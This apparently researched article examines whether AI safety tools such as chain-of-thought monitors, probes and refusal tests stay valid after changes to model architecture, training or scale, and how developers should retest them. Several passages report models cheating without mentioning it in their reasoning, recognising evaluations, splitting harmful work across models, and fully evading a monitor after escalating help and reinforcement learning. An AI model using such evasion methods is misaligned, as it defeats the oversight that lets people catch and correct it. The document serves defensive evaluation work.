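Running the same weights at different loop counts is the easiest way to test the effect of depth, because the data, training and number of parameters stay the same. In experiments on Ouro that used this method, extra loops lowered the model's monitorability on some tasks while barely improving its ability.

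If Astra runs some layers twice, OpenAI could do the same with it by running them only once. Astra would then also be worse at most tasks, so it might write more simply because it needs to. It should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of that lower ability. If Astra with fewer loops is about as easy to monitor as that model, while full Astra is harder to monitor than ordinary models of its own ability, depth is the likely cause.

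Another problem is that a model trained only with two loops may produce nonsense when run with one, and a monitor's score on nonsense means little. A developer who expects to need this test should train at least a research version of the model with a varying number of loops, as was done for Huginn.

Changing the number of loops after training can't show what the model would have learned without them. During reinforcement learning, a model with spare depth may learn to skip a step in its text if it still gets the reward. It may keep skipping that step when it has fewer loops, even if its answers get worse. The test would therefore underestimate the damage that looping did during training.

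### Matching models on depth and ability

To include the effects of training, researchers have to train separate models. A 30-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as a 60-layer model that runs them once, so a difference between the two would come from reusing weights. Comparing them with a 30-layer model that runs its layers once would show the effect of depth. If both deep models are equally hard to monitor, and harder than the shallow one, a developer should worry about depth whether it comes from adding layers or repeating them.

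These three models would not be equally capable after the same training, so researchers also have to match them on ability. One way is to save many checkpoints of each model and compare those with the same score on a broad set of tasks. Researchers should use scores from tasks with normal reasoning, because that performance is what a developer gives up by choosing a different design. If they match the models on tasks without written reasoning, they remove differences in the ability through which depth may cause harm, and looping will look harmless.

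*SMELT* (2026), which Raschka describes, already solves part of this problem by comparing looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same compute per token, the same total parameters and the same cache size. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. They have narrower layers to offset the extra compute, and more experts to restore the number of parameters. *SMELT* estimates, from experiments with up to 54 billion parameters, that looped models need about 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

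If those savings held at the frontier, a developer who avoided loops for the sake of monitorability would need roughly 7% to 22% more training compute to reach the same loss. SMELT did not measure monitorability, but pairs of models built this way and given the same post-training would be good subjects for OpenAI's evaluation suite.

The post-training is needed because it can erase an effect of the architecture. The full-bandwidth transformer passes a vector forward with each written token. A base model of this design with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems with equal or better accuracy, but according to Raschka, the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning. The study didn't include an ordinary model with more layers, so we can't separate the effect of the vectors from that of extra computation.

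### Matching the length of the reasoning

Comparing models at equal reasoning length can also mislead. OpenAI found that much of Astra's gap closes at longer matched lengths, so Astra's text is often about as informative as GPT-5.6 Sol's when Astra writes as much. But shorter reasoning is one of the main ways in which more depth or more capability would hurt a monitor. Matching on length excludes the harm from shorter reasoning, whatever caused it.

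Astra writes less than its predecessor at each effort level, so matching the length of their chains means running Astra at a higher effort. A user who keeps the old setting gets the full drop in the monitor's performance. Researchers should report comparisons at both the same setting and the same length. The first shows how much performance the monitor loses in use, and the second shows whether the text itself has become less honest or less clear. Neither comparison identifies the cause without a matched model.

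### Comparing unwritten ability with overall ability

A developer who can't train matched pairs at full scale can still check whether a change favours unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing the gain on tasks without a chain of thought with the gain in overall ability, and then comparing that with the historical pattern. As a formula:

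excess = gain without reasoning − s × overall gain

where s is how many points models have usually gained without reasoning for each point of overall gain. Suppose s has been 0.6, and a new design raises the overall score by 10 points and the score without reasoning by 11. Past progress predicts a gain of 6, so the excess is 5 points. An excess near zero would support the view that the design is no worse than any other route to a better model.

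This is a better baseline than a trend over time. If Astra were an unusually large step forward in everything, it would be far above the trend over time but close to the line that relates the two kinds of ability. Redwood recommends first fine-tuning each model on similar tasks, so that no model scores too low just because it isn't used to answering immediately. The tasks should also include the abilities that matter most for safety, such as subverting oversight, since a gain in competition maths may not carry over to them.

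The calculation can identify a cause only when exactly one thing changed. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report results for research prototypes as well as released models, and to let outside experts check them. Developers can most easily change only the number of loops in a prototype. Abandoning a design is also cheaper at that stage than after a full training run.

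## Does keeping the architecture fixed keep tools valid?

If loops made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, a developer could avoid the problem by not using them. Proposals to restrict successor models to vetted architectures apply the same reasoning to every design change. To justify giving up better designs, these proposals need evidence that tools stay valid while the architecture stays the same and separate evidence that tools tend to fail when it changes, because either claim could be true without the other.

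### The case for vetted architectures

Many safety tools depend on particular components of a model. Circuit analysis often tracks attention heads, which a pure state-space model doesn't have. A chain-of-thought monitor needs written reasoning, which a model that reasons in vectors doesn't produce. A developer who rules out such designs at least keeps these tools usable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a milder version of this. It advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. It names transformers and mixtures of experts as designs that can't reason at length without writing out their reasoning. Developers could therefore follow this advice and still change architectures, as long as the new one has this property.

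The case is stronger when AI systems do the design work. They may adopt every change that improves efficiency, however hard the result is to interpret, and leave interpretability researchers studying outdated models. Automated design has already produced hard-to-interpret results in electronics. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish two audio tones. Some parts of the circuit were essential even though they were not wired to the path from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring parts, which a wiring diagram would not show.

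The same example also shows a weakness in vetting. A rule that allowed only known chips would have permitted Thompson's circuit, because his algorithm found an unexpected use for an existing kind of chip.

### Two bets on stable structure

Safety work based on a network's internals relies on two assumptions: that the structures researchers study will stay stable enough, as models improve, for existing techniques to find them, and that these structures will keep predicting how the model behaves. Keeping a vetted architecture helps the first assumption hold but does little for the second.

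Critics who doubt both bets use the idea of a substrate, the environment an algorithm runs in. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it and from the physical parts it uses. A cash register adds numbers, but it could add them in base ten or binary, with gears or electronics. Likewise, a language model predicts tokens, and its substrate is the transformer and the chips it runs on.

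Understanding a program on one substrate may not help someone understand it on another. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any computer program. But someone who understood a program running in the Game of Life would struggle to debug the same program on a laptop.

The table lists ways a change of substrate could defeat a safety tool and shows whether a rule allowing only vetted architectures would prevent each one.

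| Change | Example | Would the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New software around the same model | A plan moves from the activations that a probe reads to an external memory | No |
| New architecture designed by people | State-space layers replace attention | Yes |
| New architecture designed by AI systems | The design works, but people barely understand it | Yes |
| Self-modification | A model changes its own structure or gives itself new tools | Only the change of structure |
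| Evasion inside one model | A model restates a deceptive plan in abstract terms that a monitor doesn't recognise | No |
| Harm spread across several models | Each model does a part that looks harmless | No |

The rule targets new architectures, but half of these changes don't need one. One of them already has experimental support. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can get vulnerable code by combining a frontier model with a weaker one, without breaking either model's safeguards. The frontier model solves the difficult but harmless subtasks, and the weaker model does the simple harmful ones.

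The evidence for the other changes is weaker. The example of evasion inside one model comes from a thought experiment by Nate Soares, and people still direct the design of frontier models. New architectures so far have also been fairly similar to earlier ones. Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention. Researchers still had to rework their tools for it, but many of the reworked tools now run.

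### The same features in different architectures

If different architectures learned unrelated features, interpretability work would have to start over with every change of design. *Towards Universality* tested whether features are shared by comparing Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model that used the same training text and tokenizer.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the Mamba feature that was most active on the same tokens:

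similarity of feature i = max over j of corr(activity of i in Pythia, activity of j in Mamba)

They repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained with a different random seed, and in a second set of autoencoders trained on the first model.

| Compared with the first Pythia's features | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
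| Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining only the autoencoders lowers the similarity from a perfect 1 to 0.81. A new seed lowers it by another 0.05, and a new architecture by only 0.02 more. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of autoencoder features, they found almost no similarity between the two architectures.

The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The closest matches, with similarities near 1, were mostly features for single tokens such as punctuation marks or digits. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A deception feature would probably be in this second group, so the average probably overstates how well safety-relevant features match.

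The two models also complete repeated patterns by the same algorithm, but Mamba stores the link between two tokens one token later than an analyst would expect. In "Ada Lovelace wrote", it stores the link between "Ada" and "Lovelace" when it processes "wrote". An analyst who patched the input to Mamba's state at "Lovelace" would see little effect and might wrongly conclude that the circuit didn't exist.

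### How far representations converge

*Towards Universality* compares when features are active, but a fitted probe also depends on where a model stores them. Researchers disagree about whether models converge on where they store features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. Researchers test it by giving two models matching inputs, such as images and their captions, and comparing how each model arranges them.

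*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater model depth or width can inflate the usual similarity scores. Correcting the scores, by using shuffled data to estimate how much similarity arises by chance, removed most of the apparent global convergence. Different models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours, but the distances between those inputs differed.

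Two later papers defend broader convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the large-scale pattern of relations between inputs is also similar across models. This similarity generally increases with capability, but it weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that global convergence remains an open question, because Gröger and colleagues' result may come from correcting a maximum over many layers.

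Architecture may affect how much models converge. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Three reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only Mistral reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. The paper suggests that for most of the models, the similarity comes from words that often appear together in training text, though its data can't rule out a deeper convergence.

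A developer can decide whether to reuse a probe without settling this debate. A fitted probe depends on exact geometry, and the two papers that tested distances both found weak agreement on them. Even the optimistic results mainly support applying the same method again, rather than reusing the fitted probe.

### What carries over from one model to another

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit. He proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

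- They do the same job.
- They sit at the same position, such as the third layer or the middle of the network.
- They appear at the same point in training.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations.

Safety tools differ in what must stay the same between the old model and the new one. A stored list of attention heads works only if the relevant heads keep the same positions, and a fitted probe works only if what it detects stays in the same region of activation space. A method for finding heads needs only some component that does the same job.

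Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

score = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

In all four sizes, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Learning curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models that differed only in seed, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' positions varied much more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A list of heads made for one model can therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture, size and training data. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, and these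 heads are among the simplest known.

Trott argues that even if software could find the circuits in every new model automatically, researchers would still need a theory to describe how models resemble each other and why. Safety developers also have a more practical reason to know what generalises, because automation makes it easy to refit a tool, but someone still has to test the refitted tool on cases with known answers.

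Some researchers don't worry much about methods that work on only one architecture. They expect the first model with advanced language abilities to be by far the hardest to understand, and later ones to be easier even if the methods have to change. They still value a method that works on several architectures, because its results probably reflect the learned algorithm rather than a quirk of one implementation. The main objection is that if language models turn out not to lead to the most powerful AI, we would learn less than we need from success with them.

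Understanding one model at each capability level may also be enough, as long as developers can make a sufficient case for using that model. This is one of the better arguments for vetted architectures because it doesn't require every design to be interpretable. But competitors can still choose a less readable design that performs better, so the argument works only if they accept the same restriction or if the readable model performs almost as well.

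### Comparing models of different designs

Developers could also look for what changed inside the new model. Programmers use a "diff" tool to see which lines of a program changed without rereading all of it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a version for language models.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for two models. The ordinary kind tends to force a match between features that differ, because its training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into three parts:

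activation in A ≈ shared features + features only A can use

activation in B ≈ shared features + features only B can use

They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. To test whether the shared part really matched the two models, they translated steering vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen3-8B. They found the shared features closest to the Llama vector and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

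v(Qwen) = Σ c_i d_i(Qwen) / Σ c_i

Here d_i is the direction of shared feature i in Qwen, and c_i is the cosine similarity between the Llama vector and the same feature's direction in Llama. A vector for sycophancy had very similar effects in both models. Its cosine similarity with any one feature in the dictionary was at most 0.38, so it was not simply a copy of one of them. A tool fitted to one model can therefore sometimes work, after translation, on a model with different coordinates, though similar replies are weaker evidence of this than a measured error rate.

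The parts of the dictionary reserved for one model revealed several differences in behaviour. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In a separate comparison with a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected political features but had not known about the copyright feature.

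The tool raises many false alarms. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that a comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model, but only a small fraction may matter. The tool can also miss real differences. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and American exceptionalism in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Finding no differences in a single run is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

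The results also provide little evidence about large design changes. All four models are transformers, so the experiments did not cover state-space or looped models, and Anthropic has not yet applied the method to frontier models. In preliminary tests, the method worked poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which has the same architecture, so it can't yet replace retesting after ordinary updates either.

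### Three conditions for trusting an old tool

A tool validated on one model can fail on a new one even if both have the same architecture, have the same representations, or pass information between steps of reasoning in the same way.

Szablewski and colleagues' activation oracle found far fewer planted habits when only the training method changed and the architecture stayed the same. Paulo and colleagues' probing method, by contrast, worked at least as well on Mamba, which has a different architecture, as on a comparable transformer.

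A safeguard can fail even when the representation behind it barely changes. In Kadadekar's quantized models, the refusal direction stayed nearly the same even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. A tool can also work without shared representations. Wang and colleagues could use the same monitor on looped and ordinary models because it read only the models' text.

Even if a model still writes its reasoning in plain words, it may not mention the behaviour that matters. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A tool can also keep working when a model reasons in vectors instead of text, as Ferreira and colleagues' probes did on maths problems.

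Each of the three conditions is useful for some tools, but none is necessary, and none is sufficient for every tool. Similar representations are a good reason to expect an old probe to work, but they matter little to a monitor that reads text. Passing information in the same way matters most for chain-of-thought monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that long reasoning should appear in the text because of how the model passes information, and this argument still applies if that stays the same. The argument doesn't cover cheating that takes only a few steps, which may be why models can cheat without writing about it.

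Keeping the architecture fixed is attractive partly because regulators could check it from a description of the model, whereas they could check whether a new model's representations resemble the old one's only after it is trained. But a rule that only required a "transformer" would be too loose, because the term also covers looped models and models that feed vectors back into themselves. A very exact specification would forbid harmless changes, such as a wider residual stream. A rule meant to protect chain-of-thought monitoring would work better if it limited opaque serial depth and required memories and messages between agents to be in text. Probes, refusals and evaluations would still need separate tests.

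### Which changes experts worry about

Experts see architectural changes as only some of the threats to current safety tools. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concludes that oversight depends on properties of current models that are likely to erode unless developers act.

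Two of the main threats to validated tools involve architecture. One is latent reasoning, which would remove much of the information that chain-of-thought monitors use. The other is models storing memories as vectors or updating their weights between sessions. Developers could avoid both by keeping reasoning and memory in text, which Taylor and colleagues recommend where possible.

Safety tools can also become less reliable when the architecture stays the same. Models are getting better at recognising evaluations and adjusting their behaviour, and further training can make their written reasoning less informative. If that happens, developers cannot simply switch to reading activations. According to Taylor, some companies are starting to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods are not ready for broad safety-critical use.

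UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. If it turns out to have no advantage, developers would lose little by following a vetted-architecture rule, but the rule would also prevent little. If latent reasoning makes models much more capable, the rule could preserve one of the best sources of oversight, but developers would have a strong incentive to break it.

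In a personal comment, Taylor calls general growth in capability the dominant problem, including models' ability to subvert oversight and to do work that people struggle to check. Restricting the architecture does not prevent this growth, because developers can keep scaling and training a vetted design. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether concepts shift during reinforcement learning and whether the shift makes new tools harder to fit afterwards. If it does, refitting could also fail, even if the architecture never changed.

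## Deciding which changes require which tests

Safety tools can fail even when the architecture stays the same, so a rule for retesting has to cover changes to training and scale as well as design. AI companies, the EU and safety researchers have all published conditions that require new tests, but each set omits some of the changes that break tools.

### Capability and compute thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguard requirements on what a model can do in a few areas of severe risk, such as biological and chemical weapons. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so these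 rules may soon change.

Capability thresholds work well for a successor that is much more capable, whatever its design. They don't detect changes that break a tool without making the model more capable, such as a new optimizer that leaves an old probe pointing in the wrong direction.

OpenAI's newer monitoring rules, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also include no rule for refitting classifiers after a design change. The monitoring system starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI requires this system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Suppose the classifiers flag 98% of real problems and the investigators confirm 95% of those, so the system catches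 93%. If the classifiers flag only 70% after a design change, the system catches about two thirds, even if the investigators work as well as before.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, adds more triggers for testing. The developer runs light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each post-training phase, and before giving the model new tools. The tests after post-training could show that a penalty on long reasoning has made the reasoning text harder to monitor, but only if they include the monitor.

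### The EU's conditions for a similar model

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer do less testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

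The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. For each risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in "relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

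That quotation comes from a PDF of the Code dated 10 July 2025. Two online transcriptions, *AI Act Documents* and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), omit architecture and affordances from the third condition and specify that the benchmarks must cover both general and risk-specific capabilities. Zacherl, a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, tells readers to follow the official PDF where the texts differ. A cautious developer can meet both versions.

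Even with architecture on the list, the third condition depends on what the developer knows or could foresee. A developer who loops a model's layers, gets the same benchmark scores and never retests the monitor may honestly know of no added risk. The Code requires a wide safety margin when information is missing but does not specify how wide.

Most successors are more capable and so fail the benchmark condition, which makes the exemption mainly useful for smaller siblings. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model at once, demonstrates that the largest is safe and applies similar mitigations to another. Relying on the exemption is risky for refusals, because a smaller sibling distilled from the largest may not have learned to refuse the same requests.

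Other parts of the Code suit design changes better. Before release, a developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. For example, it could list "a layer runs more than once per token" or "the monitor catches fewer than 90% of test cases", and a design change that caused either would then trigger a retest. The Code also requires an update when developments materially undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

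### Reporting depth and stating premises

Redwood Research proposes that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, and that third parties verify the figures. Outside experts would review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design or training method greatly increases opaque serial depth, though Redwood doesn't specify how large an increase would count.

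Each company would also publish in advance what evidence it would need to accept a riskier architecture. Redwood suggests stress tests in which researchers try to get the model to misbehave without the monitor noticing, and checks on whether the model's real misbehaviour shows up in its reasoning. The depth trigger would catch loops and latent reasoning, but not a new optimizer or a loss of refusals.

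A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* bases its safety case on two claims: the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and the monitor catches dangerous reasoning when the model writes it. According to the roadmap, the whole approach depends on reasoning models staying in use. These models must generate language, compute over more than one forward pass, and leave traces that people can read as language, directly or after translation. Latent reasoning would qualify if someone could translate the vectors reliably, which Ferreira and colleagues managed in maths but not on commonsense questions.

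It's easier to decide what to retest when the premises are stated. Adding loops to the model could invalidate the claim about what it can do without writing out its reasoning, and penalizing long reasoning could invalidate the claim about the monitor. If a retest shows that a premise is false, refitting a tool won't help and the developer needs a different argument. The roadmap also requires a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that doesn't need readable reasoning.

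The table shows whether each trigger would lead a developer to retest the affected tools.

| Change | Capability threshold | EU "similarly safe" conditions | Depth trigger | Safety case based on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more parameters, same design | Yes | Yes, through benchmark scores | Rarely | Yes |
| Layers run twice, similar scores | No | If the developer foresees more risk | Yes | Yes |
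| Hybrid attention or experts, similar scores | No | If the developer foresees more risk | Rarely | No |
| New optimizer, similar scores | No | If the developer foresees more risk | No | No |
| Penalty on long reasoning | No | If the developer foresees more risk | No | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | No | If the developer foresees more risk | No | No |

### Five questions about any change

No trigger in the table covers every change, but a developer can get most of the way with these questions:

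1. Does the new model have newly trained weights? If so, refit every fitted tool. If it started from the old weights, score the old tools on it first and refit the ones that fall below their limits.
2. Did the change replace a component that a method reads, such as the attention heads? If so, adapt the method before refitting.
3. Can the model do more reasoning without writing, or did training reward or penalise the reasoning text? If either is true, retest the chain-of-thought monitor and measure what the model can do without writing.
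4. Can the model do more than the old one, or use more computation, tools or memory than in the last evaluation? If so, repeat the capability and behaviour evaluations.
5. Did the weights, their precision or the decoding settings change? If so, repeat the refusal test on the exact version that users will get.

### How many test cases a retest needs

The glossary that Zacherl reproduces mentions large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, but the Code sets no minimum, so developers have to choose their own numbers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 framework for a similar gap, because the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

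Suppose a monitor caught 95% of known bad transcripts from the old model (its recall), and the developer wants to know if recall has fallen to 90%. The number of bad transcripts needed from each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.90. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm about a change at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per model. Detecting a fall to 93% would take about 2,200. With only 50 cases per model, the developer would notice a fall to 90% about one time in six.

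It is safer to set a minimum recall and require the results on the new model to clear it, because finding no significant fall doesn't show that recall stayed the same. For the 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%, the monitor has to catch at least 400 of 430 cases. A monitor whose true recall is still 95% would pass about 97% of the time.

For the most dangerous behaviour, a developer may want a test with no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 300 cases, this chance is 5% when m is 0.99%, so a perfect score puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses.

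Reworded versions of the same case aren't independent. Suppose the 300 cases are 30 versions each of ten scenarios, and the monitor always catches either all the versions of a scenario or none. The developer then has only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate test on harmless transcripts. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 transcripts per model, but harmless transcripts are much easier to collect than examples of serious misbehaviour.

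### Why old test cases may be too easy

To retest a chain-of-thought monitor, developers need transcripts from the new model. Running the monitor on the old model's transcripts would give the same result as before, because neither the monitor nor the transcripts have changed.

Even then, the old tasks may call only for misbehaviour that the old model could manage, and a more capable model may find subtler ways to misbehave. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of crude cases but only 60% of subtle ones. On a test set with 400 crude cases and 30 subtle ones, it would catch about 93% overall. If half the misbehaviour in real use were subtle, it would catch only about 78%.

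The old tasks may also be too easy for the new model. If it can now do them without writing out its reasoning, they no longer test whether the monitor can follow reasoning that the model has to write down. The developer should therefore first measure what the model can do without written reasoning, then include tasks well beyond that level.

Tests of evasion have to become harder too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes experiments giving models increasing help to evade a monitor: an explanation of how it works, specific hiding strategies, unmonitored space to plan in, automated searches for better strategies, and finally reinforcement learning. Enough reinforcement learning led to complete evasion. For monitoring during deployment, the roadmap recommends giving the model every kind of help that fits in a prompt, since it may come across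 such advice in use. How much reinforcement learning a monitor should withstand is still unresolved.

### A worked upgrade

Suppose a developer trained a dense 60-layer model with Adam, then trained its successor from scratch with Muon. The successor also has 60 layers, but it is a hybrid mixture-of-experts model that runs its layers twice. The developer uses probes as the first stage of its monitoring and relies on a chain-of-thought monitor in its safety case.

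The developer first checks the model's depth, before training. By Redwood's approximation, running the layers twice raises the depth from 5,160 to 10,320, and the linear attention adds somewhat more. If the loops share cache slots, depth has no fixed limit and the developer should change the design. Otherwise, the doubling is a reason to retest the monitor but not to reject the model.

The table lists the remaining work in order. The limits are examples, and a developer should set its own before seeing any results.

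| Tool | Decision | What the retest must include | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes used in monitoring | Refit and revalidate | Both loops, several kinds of input, a comparison with the input text alone | Recall or false alarms outside the limit, with no substitute |
| Capability evaluations | Keep the tasks, run them again | The highest permitted loop count, the product's own harness | A dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards |
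| Test of unwritten ability | Keep the method, add harder tasks | Dangerous tasks with no written reasoning | Success at a task that the safety case assumes needs writing |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Keep the monitor, revalidate | 430 new bad transcripts, including attempts at evasion | Fewer than 400 caught |
| Refusal training | Repeat the training, validate as new | Harmful and harmless prompts by category, on every version released | A large loss in a severe category, confirmed on new prompts |
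| Behaviour evaluations | Keep the scenarios, run them again | Separate results for runs where the model suspects a test | Serious misbehaviour, or too much suspicion to judge |
| Steering vectors and lenses | Refit | Records of which experts run | None, unless a safeguard uses them |
| Sparse autoencoders | Retrain, redesign for recurrent states | Features in the residual stream and in the states | None, unless a safeguard uses them |
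| Circuit claims | Replace | Patching of states and blocks, with free and frozen experts | None, unless the safety case cites them |

The developer should refit the probes before reinforcement learning starts, because it needs them to monitor that training. It should check them again after each training phase. It should also switch off the old probes, because they can fail silently.

The test of unwritten ability can overestimate or underestimate that ability. The roadmap warns that a model may use its reply as a chain of thought if the developer blocks only the separate reasoning section. A test that allows no extra tokens may underestimate the model, because even meaningless filler tokens give it room for more parallel computation. The developer should therefore allow filler tokens but block reasoning in words.

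Suppose the successor passes the first three tests in the table, but the monitor catches only 391 of the 430 bad transcripts (91%). The requirement is 400, so deployment stops. The developer can make this decision without knowing whether the loops, experts, attention or optimizer caused the drop.

The developer may need to know this to fix the problem. It could also let the monitor ask the model follow-up questions, or run the layers only once if it trained the model to work that way. After any fix, the monitor needs to be tested on 430 new transcripts, because a developer who keeps adjusting it on the same ones will eventually get a pass that is only weak evidence that the monitor works.

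### What it costs to test everything, or too little

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations and risks. Collecting the cases may take longer. If the developer wanted 430 bad transcripts for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, and each took a person half an hour to check, the checking alone would take 2,150 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

A smaller test uses 430 transcripts, 43 for each kind of misbehaviour. It can detect a small fall in the monitor's average detection rate, and a large fall for one kind, such as from the usual 41 of 43 caught to 21. It would probably miss a fall from 95% to 90% for a single kind.

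Finding the cause of a failure can take more testing than detecting it. The upgrade makes four changes, so testing every combination would take 16 prototypes. Five prototypes would be enough to test the original design and each change separately, but they wouldn't reveal harm that occurs only when changes are combined.

Running the safeguards also has a cost. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

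Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The developer should repeat any test that gives a surprising result on new cases before abandoning the design, and keep the model on hold in the meantime.

Testing too little is riskier than testing too much because many of these failures are silent. A fall in recall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of misses. If a model attempts something seriously harmful once in a million runs, it would make about 100 attempts in 100 million runs, and the monitor would miss about ten of them instead of five.

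A developer who can't run every test should first cut work on tools that no safeguard or safety case uses, such as the old circuit claims. The Code also allows a developer to reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. In this upgrade, the developer can reuse the lists of risks and many of the evaluation tasks, but none of the measured error rates.
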